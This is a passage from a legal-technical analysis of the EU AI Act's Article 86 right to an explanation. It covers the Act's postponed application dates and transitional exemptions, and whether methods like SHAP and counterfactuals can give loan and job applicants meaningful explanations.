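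Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. This follows the RAILS advice that new individual rights should be "well coordinated with existing entitlements". It prevents a bank from having to answer the same question under three laws with slightly different wording. Article 86 may therefore add little for the loan applicant, who can use Article 15 GDPR if the bank refused her automatically and the Consumer Credit Directive if a loan officer took part. It would matter more if she had applied for a mortgage and an officer had made the decision.

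The case against Article 86 depends largely on what "main elements" means. A bank might say that its system gave the applicant a low score, that its officer gave this score great weight, and that these were the main elements of the decision. The applicant would then know how the bank used the score, but not why it was low. The drafting history gives the bank's reading some support. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that deployers explain the decision's main parameters and "the related input data", but the final text leaves out the input data. Under recital 171, however, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and a bare reference to a score does not do that. The CJEU reasoned from the same purpose in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so it would probably reject the bank's reading.

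A deployer may also be unable to give a better answer. The RAILS authors noted that customers who buy AI as an online service often cannot see how the technology works. Article 86 does not require the provider to help, so the bank depends on its contract and the instructions provided under Article 13. It could refuse to buy a system that cannot explain its scores. A large bank probably has the bargaining power to insist on explanations, but a small employer that subscribes to recruitment software may not.

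Enforcement is another weak point. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of many duties, but Article 86 is not one of them, so penalties for ignoring it depend on national law. The right also depends on a person requesting an explanation, and many people will not. SAFE proposes treating explanations of credit scores as a public good. This is useful because a fault that one applicant discovers in a scoring model may affect thousands of others who never asked for an explanation.

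Article 86 also has less obvious gaps. An AI system that is part of a medical device can be high-risk because of product safety law, but if it is not also in Annex III, a patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The RAILS authors had complained that the proposal's definition of AI covered almost every computer program. The final definition is narrower and, according to recital 12, should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The bank that refuses anyone with debts above 40% of income would therefore probably owe no explanation under Article 86. This does little harm, since such a rule is easy to explain and the Consumer Credit Directive also applies to it.

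Article 86 thus adopts the principle the RAILS authors argued for, that whoever uses the system owes the affected person an answer. Its wording is weaker than that of the Platform Work Directive, which sets deadlines and requires a contact person.

### When the rules apply

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than two weeks before that date the European Union published a regulation postponing them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13 and the duties of providers and deployers. One of those duties is to tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them. Without this notice, a rejected job applicant may not know to ask about the system's role.

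Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the new regulation neither amends nor postpones it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. A company could object that the rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed, so no such system is legally high-risk yet. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists.

Article 111(2) gives the company a stronger argument. Under the amended text, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes deployers. Read literally, this exempts the bank or employer from Article 86 for every Annex III system in use today, and the exemption could continue after December 2027. According to a recital, the decisive date is when the first unit of a model reached the market.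 If a software company sells a recruitment system to one employer in 2026, it can keep selling the same design to others in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

Ebers and colleagues had already criticised the 2021 proposal's generous treatment of existing systems. How these systems are treated now depends largely on what counts as a significant change. A bank that retrains its scoring model every month on new data may argue that the design has stayed the same, even though an identical applicant could get a different score the next month. Neither the GDPR nor the Consumer Credit Directive exempts older systems in this way, so a rejected borrower can rely on those laws instead of Article 86 for now, but a rejected job applicant has no comparable right.

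## Can the explanations that the law asks for be technically meaningful?

A bank can tell a rejected applicant only what it can find out about its own model. The CJEU requires an intelligible account of the procedure the bank actually applied. If the model weighs several hundred variables, it is uncertain whether any short account can be both true and useful.

In the abstract of his talk for Umeå University, Ebers linked trust in AI to explanations that suit their audience, but left open whether existing methods can provide them. He and his RAILS colleagues were openly sceptical about one requirement of the 2021 proposal.

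### An indirect ban on black boxes?

Article 14 of the 2021 proposal required providers to build high-risk systems so that people could oversee them. The overseers had to be able to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system. Ebers and colleagues objected that such understanding was not feasible at the time for some AI systems, so the provision could ban them indirectly. They argued that if the Commission wanted such a ban, the text should at least state it openly. They similarly called the requirement that training data be free of errors "quite impossible to meet".

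Their objection to Article 14 is convincing only about the word "fully". A person can understand a system's capacities and limitations without knowing its inner workings. A loan officer, for example, can know that a scoring model is often wrong about self-employed people because the bank has compared old scores with actual repayments. But nobody can list every limitation of a model with hundreds of variables, since it may fail on combinations that never came up in testing.

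The adopted Article 14 is more modest. Overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. An indirect ban on opaque models is therefore unlikely, and a bank may use one if its staff know when to distrust it. The RAILS paper also called it strange that the proposed Article 14 did not oblige users to ensure human oversight. Article 26 of the adopted Act requires deployers to assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

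An officer who knows when to distrust a model still cannot tell an applicant why it refused her unless the bank has a method for explaining individual decisions.

### Two ways to explain the same refusal

SHAP is a feature attribution method, which gives each input a number for its share in the result, while methods such as DiCE search for counterfactual explanations. The two approaches can describe the same refusal very differently. Suppose the bank's model approves a loan only if the applicant's income is at least €30,000 and her debts are at most €10,000. The applicant has an income of €28,000 and debts of €12,000, so she fails both conditions.

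SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are income and debts. The calculation starts with a reference person and replaces that person's data with the applicant's, one input at a time. The table shows the model's result at each stage, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

| Data used | Reference: approved customer (€35,000 income, €8,000 debts) | Reference: refused customer (€35,000 income, €12,000 debts) |
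|---|---|---|
| Reference person's income and debts | 1 | 0 |
| Applicant's income, reference person's debts | 0 | 0 |
| Reference person's income, applicant's debts | 0 | 0 |
| Applicant's income and debts | 0 | 0 |

The first comparison is with the approved customer. If the calculation replaces the customer's income with the applicant's before doing the same for debts, the change in income turns approval into refusal (−1) and the change in debts has no further effect (0). In the opposite order, debts get the −1 and income gets the 0. SHAP averages the two orders, so income gets (−1 + 0) / 2 = −0.5 and debts get (0 − 1) / 2 = −0.5. These add up to −1, the full difference between the customer's approval and the applicant's refusal.

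If the applicant paid off €2,000 of her debts, the model would refuse her again because of her income. If she instead raised her income to €30,000, it would refuse her because of her debts. But she might wrongly conclude that each factor was half the problem and that improving one would help.

If the refused customer is the reference person, no replacement changes the result, so both attributions are zero. According to this explanation, neither income nor debts counted against her, although she fails both conditions.

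Both calculations are correct, but they use different comparisons. In practice, SHAP usually averages over many reference people. If the model would approve 60% of them, each factor gets −0.3, and if it would approve only 10%, each gets −0.05. The bank can therefore make both factors look more or less important by choosing whom to compare the applicant with, without changing the model. She would need to know the reference group to interpret the numbers, and even then she couldn't work out the two limits from them.

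A counterfactual explanation is more helpful here. The bank can tell her that it would have accepted her with an income of €30,000 and debts of €10,000. If she earns €31,000 but the bank recorded her income wrongly, she can also see that correcting this mistake would not be enough.

Other models allow several counterfactuals. Suppose a second bank approves people whose income exceeds their debts by at least €20,000, but requires only €15,000 in certain postcodes. The applicant's income exceeds her debts by €16,000, and she lives outside those postcodes. She would have got the loan with €4,000 more income, with €4,000 less debt or with an address in one of those postcodes. All three counterfactuals are true, but a bank that fears a discrimination claim has a reason not to mention the third.

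### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) made this conflict of interest central to their argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, written while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as a company helping doctors to use its skin cancer detector, from adversarial ones, such as a refused loan. They argue that a complicated model's decision has no unique true reason, so the explainer can choose from many plausible explanations, and an outsider has no objective basis for calling the choice wrong.

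They supported this with experiments on standard datasets. Four explanation methods, applied to the same model and the same person, identified different inputs as most important. On German credit data with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

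The breast cancer result is the most worrying, because it suggests that a customer could receive a normal-looking explanation from a model that has learned nothing. The number of counterfactuals is less worrying, because a hundred true statements about what would have changed the outcome do not contradict one another, and anyone with access to the model can check each of them by running it. The danger is that the bank will pick the one most convenient for itself.

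Bordt and colleagues considered whether an outside examiner could prevent this. They concluded that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing them across different groups. This is good advice for an authority, but the applicant cannot query the system.

A rule could also restrict the bank's choice in advance. *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* argues that disclosing how a company develops and uses its system could drastically reduce the scope for manipulating explanations, and calls this disclosure a precondition for explanations. If a bank had to record its explanation method and reference group before it refused anyone, it could not choose them to suit a particular complaint.

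### What lawyers and practitioners think

Even an accurate explanation is useless if the recipient cannot understand it. State and colleagues tested how well experts on the GDPR and automated decisions understood explanations of a credit model, which these experts should find easier than most bank customers do. They trained the model on South German loan data, and it was about 82% accurate. They contacted around thirty experts, received nine completed questionnaires, and held six follow-up interviews.

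Each expert took the role of a bank's legal consultant and assessed explanations of why a model had rejected two customers. The model had correctly classified one as high-risk and misjudged the other. All the experts saw a SHAP chart of the whole model. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart, counterfactuals from DiCE, and rules from LORE, a method that gives one rule behind the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

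The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The chart of the whole model helped least, and they preferred explanations of the individual decision. A small majority thought that DiCE would let a customer contest the refusal, while they were evenly split on the individual SHAP chart. But they considered both inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One wrote that the counterfactuals seemed "great to make a customer happy" but did not help assess the risk of discrimination. The experts' answers were nearly the same for the customer the model had classified correctly and the one it had misclassified.

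Six experts judged DiCE and only four judged LORE, so the study cannot rank the methods reliably. The participants also saw fairly raw output, which one interviewee called "a very good intermediate level before the final product". Several wanted plain text instead of charts, which a bank could easily provide. But better wording would not solve the problem of lawfulness, because a clear sentence about the applicant's debts does not show how the model treats other people.

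Practitioners have similar doubts. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) contacted 50 people who work on law, policy or AI development and interviewed the eight who agreed. One was a legal expert at a university, and the others worked for companies, mainly consultancies and AI firms. The interviewees complained that the AI Act does not specify what counts as interpretable, and that few companies have staff who can use explanation methods properly. One considered SHAP too technical for most end users. Several feared that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to comply. They recommended rules for individual sectors and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test their systems under supervision.

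A sample of eight volunteers is not enough to show how common these problems are. Two of them said that understandable models are less accurate, and one called this "a fundamental trade-off", but experiments by Bordt and colleagues suggest that the trade-off does not always exist. On a diabetes dataset, linear regression, which is a simple weighted sum, performed about as well as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions. A bank that claims to need an opaque model should therefore have to show how much accuracy it would lose with a simpler one.

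### Ten methods scored against the AI Act

Companies that do use opaque models have to choose an explanation method. To help them, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on several properties in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model. Robustness is whether the explanation stays similar when the data change slightly, and whether it resists manipulation. Sparsity is how few features it uses. The team's legal expert worked out which properties each provision of the Act requires, and the team used a formula to combine the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

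SHAP scored highest for the right to an explanation in Article 86. It received 5 out of 5 for faithfulness, 4 for robustness and 3 for sparsity, which gives an average of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. DiCE averaged about 0.67. It received 4 for both faithfulness and sparsity but only 2 for robustness, because repeated runs can produce different counterfactuals. LIME, which had the lowest marks for robustness, averaged only 0.4.

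These figures look more exact than they are. The ratings come from the research literature, not new experiments. ChatGPT proposed the first estimates, and Sovrano and colleagues then revised every one. They warn that the scores allow only comparisons among the ten methods and do not prove legal compliance. The ranking stayed the same when they varied the weight of each legal requirement by up to 0.2, but this test did not vary the underlying ratings.

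SHAP's top mark for faithfulness is also hard to reconcile with the loan example, where the exact Shapley values were zero for both conditions the applicant failed. Those values were faithful to the comparison with a refused customer, but that comparison was not what she wanted to know about. The score also does not measure whether a customer can use the explanation. The CJEU thought a counterfactual might be sufficient in CK's case, so a bank that chose SHAP only for its higher score could end up with the less useful explanation.

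*How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024) is more pessimistic about the available methods. It concludes that different areas of law need explanations with different properties, and that current methods don't adequately provide these properties, especially correctness. The choice of method therefore depends on the legal claim as well as the model.

### How much does an explanation have to show?

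Some of this criticism assumes that the law demands the complete truth about a model. Gyevnar and colleagues note that EU law treats transparency as a means to other values rather than a goal in itself. If the aim is to let the applicant contest her refusal, she needs to know which of her data the bank used and which changes would have altered the result. She doesn't need the "unique true reason" that Bordt and colleagues say does not exist. This is a good reply if she suspects a typing error, but it is weaker if she suspects discrimination, because she would also need to know how the bank treats other applicants.

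A bank can also avoid post-hoc explanations by using a model that people can read and printing its limits of €30,000 and €10,000 in the letter of refusal. Douglas argues in Tech Policy Press that post-hoc explanations merely approximate the model's reasoning and may be wrong, but goes too far in concluding that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models. If the bank reruns an opaque model with debts of €9,000 and the model approves the loan, that counterfactual is exact, although it leaves the rest of the model unexplained. Bordt and colleagues recommend interpretable models where society is unwilling to leave the company any discretion, but they knew of no research on how such models perform when the parties have opposed interests. If several simple models are equally accurate, a bank could still choose the one whose reasons sound best.

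If an employer uses a large language model to rank job applications, nobody can read the reasons for a ranking directly from the model. As of late 2026, interpretability researchers can identify some of the internal features and steps that contribute to such a model's output, but they cannot fully explain why it ranked one applicant below another. The employer can prompt the model to explain the ranking and will get a fluent answer, but that answer may not match the computation that produced the ranking.

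The applicant may need a justification, meaning the grounds on which the decision is acceptable, more than an explanation. Bordt and colleagues cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who holds that data protection law requires those who make automated decisions to justify them rather than describe their heuristics. To justify its debt limit, the bank would have to show that people with debts above €10,000 default more often and that the limit does not unfairly disadvantage a protected group. It can do this without examining the model's inner workings, by using repayment records that an authority can check.

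But justifying a reason is of little use to the applicant if she was refused for a different one. The bank could defend its debt limit convincingly even if its model had refused her because of her postcode. To rule this out, someone has to rerun the model with only her postcode changed.
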